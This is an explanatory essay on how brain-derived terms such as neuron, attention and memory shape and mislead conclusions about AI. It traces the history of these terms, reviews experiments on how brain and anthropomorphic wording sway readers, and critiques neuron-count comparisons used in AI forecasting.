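# Brain words in AI: how terms such as neuron, synapse and cortex mislead arguments about what AI can do

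## Where AI's brain words come from and what they name today

Much of the technical vocabulary of artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the study of brains and minds, including the terms "neural network", "neuron", "attention", "memory" and "learning". These words usually do no harm, because the people who use them at work know what they mean by them, but they can mislead anyone who draws conclusions about an AI system from the word itself.

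The language models behind today's chatbots contain a component called "attention". In people, attention is the capacity to concentrate on one thing and ignore others, partly at will. The component computes, for each word in a passage, how much information to mix in from each of the other words it has access to, and nothing in that arithmetic corresponds to effort. If a model overlooks a sentence in a long document, a reminder to concentrate may help, but the component's name is no evidence that it will, or that the model overlooked the sentence for lack of concentration.

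People also infer shared properties from shared names when they forecast how soon AI will match human abilities. They reason the other way too, concluding that if a model has no part that corresponds to some brain region, it must lack whatever that region does.

### From nerve nets to language models

The borrowing began in neuroscience. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, wanted to describe the nervous system mathematically. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943) starts from the physiology of its day. A neuron has a cell body and an axon, the fibre that carries its output. Synapses join the axon of one neuron to the body of the next. A neuron sends an impulse once its excitation passes a threshold.

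They then proposed a simplified model in which a neuron either fires or does not. It fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active within a very short interval, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only significant delay is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes.

Under those assumptions, a neuron behaves like a statement that is either true or false. A neuron with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only if both inputs are active, which is the logical "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". McCulloch and Pitts proved that logical expressions of a certain class can describe any network without loops, and that every expression in that class has a matching network. As an example, they drew a small network that reproduces an illusion in which a cold object held briefly to the skin feels hot.

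McCulloch and Pitts did not think they had explained the brain when they introduced the analogy. Real neurons change with use, a property their model neurons lacked. They replaced changing nets with formally equivalent fixed ones, but warned in the same paper that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation." They thought learning was a lasting physical change that survives sleep, anaesthesia and coma.

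Computer designers took up the comparison almost at once. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the EDVAC, an early design for a digital computer, cited only one work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper. Von Neumann devoted a chapter to whether the machine was brain-like enough, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built learning into the model. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) complained that the earlier models were logical contrivances with wiring far too exact for any real nervous system, and proposed a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" whose connections were largely random. Light-sensitive points, which he called a retina, send impulses to association cells. Each association cell adds up its excitatory and inhibitory impulses and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Cells that have been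 active gain "value", so their later impulses have more effect and the same image tends to produce the same response again. Rosenblatt attached this adjustable number to the cell, whereas later networks attach it to the connection. He thought the analogy with biology "should be readily apparent to the reader."

Newspapers used brain words too. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes the *New York Times* headline of July 13, 1958: "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself." The machine was the perceptron, a room-size device with 400 light sensors that sorted images. Rosenblatt (1958) made the comparison himself in his laboratory's own magazine, presenting the perceptron as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind."

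Rosenblatt had called his position "connectionist", meaning that a nervous system stores what it has learned in its connections, not as copies of what it has seen. In the 1980s the word returned as the name of a movement. David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Geoffrey Hinton and others trained networks with several layers, and in 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Many connectionists meant their networks as theories of the mind, so they naturally used psychological words. Some networks also drew on real biology. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 pattern-recognition network on recordings from single cells in the visual cortex, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were using a practical descendant of it to read handwritten digits.

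"Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models. Until then the favoured networks for language were recurrent. They read one word at a time and carried a running state forward through loops, much as the brain's circuits feed back on themselves. The transformer dropped the loops, but the field kept its brain vocabulary. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* treats the transformer's arrival as the point where AI turned away from neuroscience, and remarks on how powerful and how unlike the brain the new design was.

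### The two neurons

An artificial neuron is one line of arithmetic:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*'s are the inputs, which are numbers. Each *w* is a weight, which sets how strongly and in which direction its input affects the total. The bias *b* shifts the total up or down. The nonlinear function *f* then transforms the total, and a common choice keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, many stacked layers could compute no more than a single weighted sum.

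Suppose a neuron has three inputs, 2, 1 and 3, with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of −0.25. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is positive, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total falls to −0.5, so the output is 0. The weights and the bias are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

McCulloch and Pitts's neuron is nearly a special case of the modern artificial neuron. Every excitatory weight is 1, the bias is minus the threshold, and the function *f* outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. A large negative weight on each inhibitory input can reproduce the veto, by which any active inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing.

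A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals mostly at its dendrites, the branches that spread out from the cell body. At a typical synapse, a pulse arriving along one cell's axon releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. If the voltage near the start of the axon passes a threshold, the cell sends its own pulse, which lasts about a millisecond and is always about the same size. The pulses vary in timing and frequency. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, over periods that run from milliseconds to years, and people have this change in mind when they compare a weight to a synapse. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons.

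About a fifth of the human brain's neurons are in the cortex, a folded sheet a few millimetres thick that forms the outer layer of the brain in mammals. Scientists link it to perception, language and planning, and its areas do different work. The area at the very back, for example, handles vision. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells. These are unrelated to the "layers" of an artificial network, which are successive steps of a calculation.

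### Inside a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The design doesn't inherently account for the order of tokens, so the model also needs information about each token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, each with two parts.

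The first part is attention. The model multiplies each token's vector by matrices of learned weights to get three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the vector for "it" in "The cup fell because it was wet", the model multiplies the query of "it" with the key of each token up to that point, entry by entry, then adds up the products and scales each sum to get a score. The softmax formula converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If "cup" and "fell" were the only tokens considered, with scores of 2 and 0, their shares would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The model would then add 88% of the value of "cup" and 12% of the value of "fell" to the vector for "it". Each layer does this many times in parallel with different matrices.

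The second part is the feed-forward layer, which contains the neurons. Each token's vector goes separately into a wide row of artificial neurons, usually several times as many as the vector has entries, and another matrix reduces their outputs to the original size. When researchers speak of a neuron in a language model, they nearly always mean one unit in such a row. Even these units don't quite fit the formula in many recent models, where each one multiplies two weighted sums together.

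After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text.

Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token in existing text, and a formula calculates the loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then usually train the model further on examples of good answers or with a score for its own outputs. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use.

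"Neuron" and "attention" both have definite meanings in a transformer, though "attention" means something very different in psychology. The Transmitter's essay points out that most operations in a network multiply activity by stored weights, while attention multiplies activity by activity, which would be hard for real neurons to do. The shares in the example above are often called attention weights, but they are not parameters, because the model computes them afresh for every text.

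"Synapse" is a looser term. Some writers use it for any parameter, although parameters also include biases and the entries in the token table. "Cortex" has no counterpart in the standard design. "Memory" can mean what training has left in the parameters, the text in the context window (the text a model can use directly while producing its next output), or notes that a program saves outside the model and pastes back in later. According to The Transmitter, transformers have no working memory of their own and make up for it by lengthening the input at each step. That is fair if one adds that the model can use vectors it has already computed for earlier tokens when it processes later ones, though it could recompute those vectors from the text.

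| Word | In the study of brains and minds | In AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | A cell that receives signals at its dendrites and sends electrical pulses to other cells | A unit that computes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function |
| Synapse | The junction through which one neuron affects another | No standard part; loosely, a parameter |
| Attention | Giving some signals priority over others, sometimes by choice | A calculation of how much each token's vector draws on those of other tokens |
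| Memory | Lasting or short-term retention of experience, in several distinct systems | Parameters, the context window, or files outside the model, depending on the speaker |
| Hallucination | A perception with no external stimulus | An output that is false or has no basis in the input |

### Borrowing in both directions

In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds* (2024), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the cognitive neuroscientist Anna Nobre describe how a field comes to use such words, a process they call conceptual borrowing. A new science has things to describe before it has names for them, so it takes terms from neighbouring fields, and each term keeps some of its old associations. They take the pattern from the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who argued in 1922 that the main concepts of the modern state were secularised theological concepts, with the omnipotent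 God becoming the omnipotent lawgiver.

AI's borrowed terms start with the name of the field. John McCarthy recalled in a 1973 debate that he came up with "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. He had earlier helped collect papers under the more sober title "Automata Studies", and was disappointed that the papers were about automata.

Psychologists and neuroscientists have also borrowed terms from computing and information theory, including encoding, decoding, channel, parallel processing and signal-to-noise ratio. Ulric Neisser's *Cognitive Psychology* (1967), which launched the field of that name, compared the psychologist's task to discovering how someone had programmed a computer. Floridi and Nobre grant that this borrowing gave the study of the mind a scientific footing, but they think it sometimes goes too far, as when researchers find brain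 activity that tracks a variable in an equation and then write as though the brain were running the equation. When neuroscientists describe brains in computing terms and engineers describe computers in brain terms, some of the apparent likeness between the two comes from the shared vocabulary.

Floridi and Nobre regard the similarities between the psychological and technical senses of "attention" as superficial and negligible. That seems too strong, because in both senses context affects how much influence each signal gets, which is presumably why the name stuck. A more serious problem is that they take it as settled that the machines are not intelligent, which a study of vocabulary can't establish. If "learning" means something different in a machine, we can't infer the machine's abilities from the word, but it doesn't follow that the machine lacks them.

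Floridi and Nobre expect attempts to reform the language to achieve nothing, and hope instead that technical meanings will correct themselves as knowledge grows. People still say that the sun rises, and almost nobody concludes that it moves around the Earth. To sell steam engines, James Watt measured the work of draft horses and defined horsepower as 33,000 pounds lifted one foot in a minute, and no one now takes the word to mean that engines resemble horses. But Watt tied the word to a quantity that anyone can measure on both a horse and an engine. "Neuron" and "attention" came with no shared unit, so there is much less to correct their meanings. Floridi and Nobre also argue from examples, and it would take experiments to show how far wording sways readers.

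People are still borrowing new terms from biology to describe AI. One is "model organism", which biologists use for a species, such as the fruit fly, that they study to learn about other species. An essay on The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence* page objects to using the term for artificial networks. It argues that findings in one species are informative about another partly because species share an evolutionary history, and networks don't share that history.

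There is some recent evidence on how much AI still takes from neuroscience besides words. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields and found a link that is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Much of what passes from neuroscience to AI is classical concepts, and most of what passes back is tools. Duarte writes that recent achievements in AI owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating ..."

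Citations are a rough measure of influence, and two commentaries on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page raise objections. According to one, citation counts may miss influence carried by people who moved between the fields. According to the other, the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and many design choices in current systems parallel supposed properties of the brain. Both points could be right without contradicting Duarte's main finding. The number of such papers can rise while their share of a fast-growing field falls, and engineers can arrive at a brain-like design without copying the brain.

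### Reasoning by analogy

None of this makes it a mistake to compare brains with models. An argument by analogy reasons from a familiar thing, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. It depends on a mapping, which matches parts of the source to parts of the target. When the source is the brain and the target is a model, the usual mapping pairs biological neurons with artificial ones and synapses with parameters.

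Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, gave the classic treatment of scientific analogy in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). In one example, she compares gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and Hesse called such shared features the positive analogy. Colour, which the balls have and molecules lack, belongs to the negative analogy. Physicists do not yet know whether molecules share some other features of the balls. These features form the neutral analogy, which is the reason for having a model, because it gives physicists ideas about what to look for next.

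The positive analogy between biological and artificial neurons includes combining many inputs, some of which raise the output and some of which lower it, and having connections whose strength changes with learning. The negative analogy includes the form of the output, since a biological neuron produces a pattern of pulses over time and a transformer's neuron produces a single number for each token. When people began comparing the two, the neutral part included how many artificial neurons would do the work of one biological neuron and whether a single unit in a model stands for a single idea.

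The risky inferences all concern the neutral part. People see that two things share a name and assume that they share an untested property too, without noticing that this is a guess. Hesse's account also helps to tell better guesses from worse ones. She held that, however many features are shared, they should have some causal connection within the source to the property in question. Neurons in the visual system recognise shapes partly by combining many inputs with different strengths. Artificial neurons also combine inputs, which was a fair reason to hope that they could learn to read digits. Biological neurons also respond less readily for a while after heavy use, but the word "neuron" gives no reason to expect a language model to tire, because that effect depends on the chemistry of the cell, which has no counterpart in the usual mapping.

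## Experiments on whether brain words change what people conclude

Experiments can test whether people draw conclusions from a borrowed word. The best-known ones on brain words are older than today's language models and concern explanations of human behaviour rather than AI.

### Irrelevant brain talk

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings on a scale from −3 (very unsatisfying) to 3 (very satisfying). One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation only restated the finding, saying that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's.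 Each explanation also had a second version, which attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This detail gave no further reason why the curse occurs.

Among 81 people with no training in neuroscience, adding irrelevant brain talk raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, or from negative to about neutral. The average for good explanations barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90, and these novices still clearly preferred the good explanations. Twenty-two students in a cognitive neuroscience class also liked the bad explanations better when they mentioned the brain. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant detail than without it.

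Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* objected that nobody can say whether a shift of this kind is large or small. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggested that the extra words may have hidden the circularity of the bad explanations, in which case any padding might have had the same effect. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested part of this with 322 new participants. Longer explanations did get higher ratings, but neuroscience raised ratings beyond the effect of length. In a further experiment, a plain mention of the brain raised ratings about as much as technical jargon did. This matters for AI because most of the brain words used there are plain ones.

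*Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023) analysed 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that brain talk does influence people's judgements, though the effects are "typically small or moderate". It found no objective change in what people understood. The effects were stronger when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or judged how convincing something was.

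In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of explanations from 430 people, ranging from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. In their statistical model, using a real explanation instead of a restatement roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating. For a participant of average expertise, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised those odds by about 40%. This second effect shrank as expertise rose and reached zero a little above the level of a science degree.

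Some results differed from those of 2008. Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that brain talk helps bad explanations more than good ones, and ratings varied about as much between psychological findings as between good and bad explanations. They had also used the curse-of-knowledge example in class for years, with 887 biology and biochemistry students. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation scored 0.83 without the brain talk and 0.28 with it. With a single example and a scientifically trained audience, brain talk can apparently lower ratings instead of raising them.

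The evidence that pictures of brains sway people is weaker than the evidence for brain words. A well-known 2008 experiment suggested that the pictures make a claim more credible, but The Psychologist reported that the result failed to replicate. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the idea that brain images have undue influence. They also pointed out that a brain image can persuade people legitimately, because it carries information.

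These findings may not carry over to AI. One proposed cause of the effect is that people generally prefer explanations that appeal to a more basic science, a preference they also show in fields other than psychology. Explanations of human behaviour that mention the brain fit this preference because behaviour depends on the brain, but calling part of a model a "neuron" only likens it to something else, without explaining it at a more basic level. However, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (2018) also lists a preference for explanations that attach an empty label to the thing explained, and "neuron" could act as such a label.

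### Changing the words for an AI system

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, varied only the name of the system. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "machine learning", "robot" and "artificial intelligence", with no description of what the system did. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in ratings of its general competence and 14% in ratings of how human-like it was. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms, and as more competent than "machine learning" or "algorithm".

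Participants then rated how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, and here the names made no significant difference. The largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, about the size of its standard error. The task mattered far more, with people rating the systems 1.73 points lower at diagnosing mental illness than at identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suggest that the explicit comparison with humans may have led people to group all the terms together as "not a human". That is possible, but AI forecasts also compare systems with humans.

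The second experiment, with 622 people, put six of the terms into short stories about a system that assigns work to employees or evaluates them. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence" doing the same job, even though "artificial intelligence" suggests the most ability. The stories came from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an algorithm and a human manager in assigning work. Langer and colleagues replicated Lee's result with "computer program" and "robot" but not with the other four terms. They conclude that wording can determine whether a study replicates. But one of the four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something besides wording must also differ between the two studies.

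Other researchers have varied whole descriptions. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products in either human-like or plain language. Overall, participants did not trust the human-like versions more. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like wording.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* ("anthropomorphic" language attributes human traits to nonhuman things). Four groups read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without anthropomorphic language. For example, the anthropomorphic version had readers wonder how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred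 to "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, on topics such as loss of human control, the replacement of doctors and teachers, and responsibility for harm. After exclusions, 815 people remained.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which express how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent. With both technologies combined, the data favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the remaining one, whether AI will match human teachers within 10 to 20 years. The articles on catastrophic risk, by contrast, made people more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing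 (about 37). The content of a text seems to change opinions much more than its style.

The result is weaker for some questions than for others. Even the frightening articles produced no clear change in beliefs about losing control of AI, and the data favoured no change on the overall measure of AI replacing human work. It isn't surprising, then, that changing the verbs did not shift these answers either. Participants also read the articles in one sitting, whereas people encounter these words over years. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure has a larger effect.

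None of these experiments tests "neuron" or "neural network" directly. Langer and colleagues left both out of their ten terms, and Hou and colleagues mainly varied wording that makes a system sound like a person. Their published sample passages use "deep learning" in both versions. No experiment tested whether readers who learn how many "neurons" a model has infer from this what it can do, which is the question that matters most for forecasts. The experiments make it unlikely that an occasional human-like phrase changes many minds in the short term, but they provide little evidence about arguments that use a brain word as a premise.

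### Human-like wording in research papers

Researchers see this vocabulary far more often than survey participants do, and they also write it. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common it is in abstracts. For each sentence about a "system", "network" or "model", they hid its name and had a small language model estimate which pronoun would fit. They counted a sentence as human-like if "he" or "she" was more probable than "it", and counted an abstract if it had at least one such sentence.

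Among almost 159,000 computer science papers, the share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Rates were highest in work on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems, and lowest in traditional areas such as syntax.

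These figures are counts of sentences that put a machine in a human role, typically through the verb, not counts of brain words. They would probably not include "The network has 4,096 neurons in each layer." The measure is also sensitive to length, because an abstract with more sentences about a model has more chances to include one that counts.

Ibrahim and Cheng also argue that the habit of thought behind the wording steers research. For example, they say researchers had models write out their reasoning in words because people reason that way, and gave less attention to methods in which a model feeds its internal vectors back into itself without turning them into text. They think researchers split text into word-like pieces because that feels natural, although working with raw bytes avoids some problems, such as sensitivity to misspellings.

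The examples show that alternatives exist, but not that vocabulary kept people from pursuing them. The second may not even be a case of human-like thinking, since a standard method for splitting text into pieces began as a data-compression algorithm. Writing out reasoning, meanwhile, has worked very well. Ibrahim and Cheng grant that human analogies have been productive, and ask only that researchers look beyond them too. Researchers can take that advice without settling whether the words caused the neglect.

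### Whether experts are immune

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, becomes strategic when speakers benefit from two of those meanings at once. For example, a company announces that its model "reasons", and the public understands the word in its everyday sense. If a critic objects, the company can say it meant the technical sense, in which the model merely produces intermediate text before its answer. They call this "glosslighting". It can happen without anyone intending it, they say, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and is rewarded with funding and attention.

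One of their examples is the 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps. The paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning", but in the text Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is actually reasoning.

LaCroix and colleagues plausibly explain how a claim can escape criticism. To explain public belief, their account needs evidence that the words mislead people, and the experiment by Hou and colleagues counts against a large immediate effect. Like Floridi and Nobre, they also tend to assume rather than show that the everyday meaning of the words overstates what the machine can do.

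The usual reply is that specialists know what they mean by such terms. LaCroix and colleagues themselves quote the researcher Rainer Rehak, who holds that the terms do no harm among AI experts but cause trouble when they spread to other fields. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly accept mental terms as useful shorthand if their scope is explicit.

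In the 1970s the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He thought the programmers themselves were the most likely to be fooled, and suggested using a meaningless name such as G0034 to see whether anyone still believed that the code understood something. Freire and colleagues report that, more recently, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have argued that calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" led even experts to overestimate models and pursue questionable research. But models also gave better answers when they produced such text, so it is hard to tell how much of the optimism came from the word.

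The neuroscience experiments offer Rehak some support, since experts were less swayed by irrelevant brain talk. But those experts were judging claims about brains, their own field. Checking an inference from a brain to a model requires knowledge of both. A machine learning engineer knows exactly what an artificial neuron computes but may have only a textbook understanding of the biological one, and a neuroscientist may have the opposite problem.

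## Neuron as a unit of computing power

People sometimes estimate how far AI is behind the brain by comparing the brain's 86 billion neurons with the number of artificial neurons in a model. This assumes that a biological neuron and an artificial one do about the same amount of computing. In a widely reported 2021 experiment, it took a deep network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single brain cell. The result seemed to provide a measured ratio between the two, and it made AI look a thousand times further behind the brain than the neuron counts suggested.

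### How a network learned to imitate a cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London investigated how complicated the relation is between the pulses a brain cell receives and those it sends out. They used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a large cell from the deeper part of a rat's cortex, rather than recording from a living one. Etay Hay and colleagues had published the simulation in 2011. It divides the dendrites into many small compartments, gives them 12 kinds of ion channel (pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane) and solves thousands of equations to calculate the voltages.

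The researchers fed this simulated cell random pulses, roughly what it would get from 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. They then used backpropagation to train an artificial network to predict, for each millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would fire, given the recent input pulses. They tested the network on input it had not seen, and repeated the process with networks of many shapes and sizes.

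The researchers first imitated a much simpler model cell, the integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires at a threshold. A single artificial neuron was enough for this. The layer 5 cell was far harder to imitate. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every point in time, succeeded with seven layers of 128 units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

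Given a random millisecond in which the cell fired and another in which it did not, the network assigned the higher probability of firing to the correct one 99.1% of the time. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* described the standard for success as 99% accuracy, which isn't quite right. Accuracy would be a less strict measure, because the cell fired only about once a second, and a network that always predicted no firing would have been correct for 99.9% of milliseconds.

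Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor. An NMDA receptor lets much current through only if the voltage around it is already raised, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether nearby synapses are active, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units between its input and output did just as well.

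Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the work compares one model with another. Nobody can yet record everything that enters and leaves a living neuron, and a real cell might be harder to imitate than the simulated one.

### From a layer count to a claim about AI

Seven layers of 128 units make 896 artificial neurons. ELSC, the researchers' institute, gave the number as 600 to 900 in *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron*, and Quanta rounded it to about 1,000. Michael London, one of the three researchers, warned in the Quanta article that this doesn't make a biological neuron 1,000 times as complex. He also said the relation between a network's depth and its complexity is "not obvious".

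Other articles were less careful. The headline of Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) presented the result as a ranking of the brain above AI. The ITPro column *The human brain is far more complex than AI researchers imagine* used it to argue against the idea that human-level AI is near, saying that each brain cell "performs the work of a whole network." Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) repeated the claim that matching one neuron's complexity takes five to eight layers, this time without London's warning.

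Alberto Romero took the argument furthest in a 2025 essay for his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. He wrote that accepting McCulloch and Pitts's neuron as a faithful picture of the biological one was the "original sin of the field", and he traced the enormous cost of today's AI to that choice. He described the network as trained on real data from a human neuron, although the data came from a simulated rat cell. He did concede that the number of units doesn't necessarily measure computing power.

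Within days, St Jules (2021) applied this inference to AI forecasting. In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he suggested that people might be underestimating animal brains by a factor of up to 1,000, and that this might push back estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. After other users objected, he added the argument's main weaknesses to his post, and later in the thread he said he thought a factor of 10 was more reasonable.

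### What the cost of imitation measures

The argument depends on a general rule that if it takes 1,000 of device B to imitate one of device A, then A is 1,000 times as powerful as B. Arithmetic is a good test of this rule because it requires the brain to do something that electronic parts do easily.

In 1971 the magazine *Electronics*, quoted in *Calculator Articles*, described a single chip with "more than 2,100 transistors" that held the logic of a four-function, 12-digit calculator. The exact product of two ten-digit numbers can have 20 digits, so the chip would need more storage. That might add several hundred transistors, for a total of about 3,000.

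Nobody has counted the brain cells a person uses for the same multiplication, but brain scans allow a rough guess. *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition* reports scans of an abacus expert adding four-digit numbers mentally, a much easier task than the multiplication. The areas that were more active than in a control task covered about 1,800 voxels, the small cubes that make up the scan. According to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*, a voxel can represent a million or so brain cells, which would bring the total to 1.8 billion. That is surely too high, because voxels vary in size and not every cell in an active area is doing arithmetic. Logothetis stresses in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* that this kind of scan picks up the mass activity of neurons. Even if only one cell in a hundred took part, the expert used 18 million cells,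 or 6,000 for every transistor in the calculator.

By the rule above, a transistor is as powerful as 6,000 brain cells. Combined with the result for the layer 5 cell, that would make a transistor millions of times as powerful as an artificial neuron. This is absurd, because calculating the weighted sum for just one artificial neuron takes a great many transistors.

A person may use far more cells than the multiplication requires. McCulloch and Pitts showed that idealised neurons can serve as logic gates, and the calculator chip had only 360 gates and 160 one-bit memories, so one or two thousand cells wired for the purpose might be enough. The artificial network may also be larger than necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues call its size an "upper bound" because a much smaller network might exist that their training did not find.

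Their warm-up shows where some of the excess comes from. The integrate-and-fire cell had 100 synapses, and it can be described almost completely by little more than 100 numbers, which are a strength for each synapse, a leak rate and a threshold. The artificial neuron that imitated it had 8,000 weights, one for every synapse at each of the previous 80 milliseconds. It needed a separate set of weights for each millisecond because it had to learn the effect of each one separately instead of using a single leak rate.

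Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, raised the general point in reply to St Jules. He noted that the study had "no reversed control", meaning that nobody had measured how many biological neurons it takes to imitate artificial ones. A simple calculation suggests that it could take many. If a cell conveys a number by how often it fires, and its pulses come at random times, a count of *N* pulses has a typical error of √*N*, so it takes about 10,000 pulses to convey a number to within 1%. A cell firing 100 times a second sends 10 pulses in a tenth of a second, so it would take 1,000 cells to convey one artificial neuron's output in that time. Brains may well use more efficient codes, but the comparison can easily give a factor of a thousand in either direction.

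Irving's other objection is that even if imitating one cell takes 1,000 units, imitating a million cells need not take a billion. An imitation of a whole circuit only has to reproduce the circuit's output, so if much of the detail inside cancels out, the number of units needed per cell could be much lower.

### A much smaller imitator

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the network was large because of the cell itself or because of the kind of network used. They suspected a mismatch of "inductive biases", the patterns that a network's design makes easy or hard to learn. They used the same simulated cell and the same data, but based the imitator's design on a neuron.

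The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has memory units that fade at different rates, and training adjusts those rates. A unit with a timescale of 25 milliseconds keeps about 96% of its value from one millisecond to the next. A small network with one hidden layer takes the incoming pulses and the current memories as input and calculates how to update each memory. A weighted sum of the memories then gives the probability of firing.

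A second version, Branch-ELM, first puts its inputs through a step modelled on dendrites. It groups synapses that are neighbours on the simulated cell and simply adds up each group's weighted signals before passing the total on.

| Network imitating the layer 5 cell | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 |
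| ELM neuron | about 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM reported to pass | 5,329 |

All five met the standard that Beniaguev and colleagues had set for predicting pulses. Imitating the same cell now took less than a thousandth as many parameters, so most of the original figure reflected the choice of model used to imitate it. The Branch-ELM neuron with 8,104 parameters is about as large as the single artificial neuron that imitated the far simpler integrate-and-fire cell.

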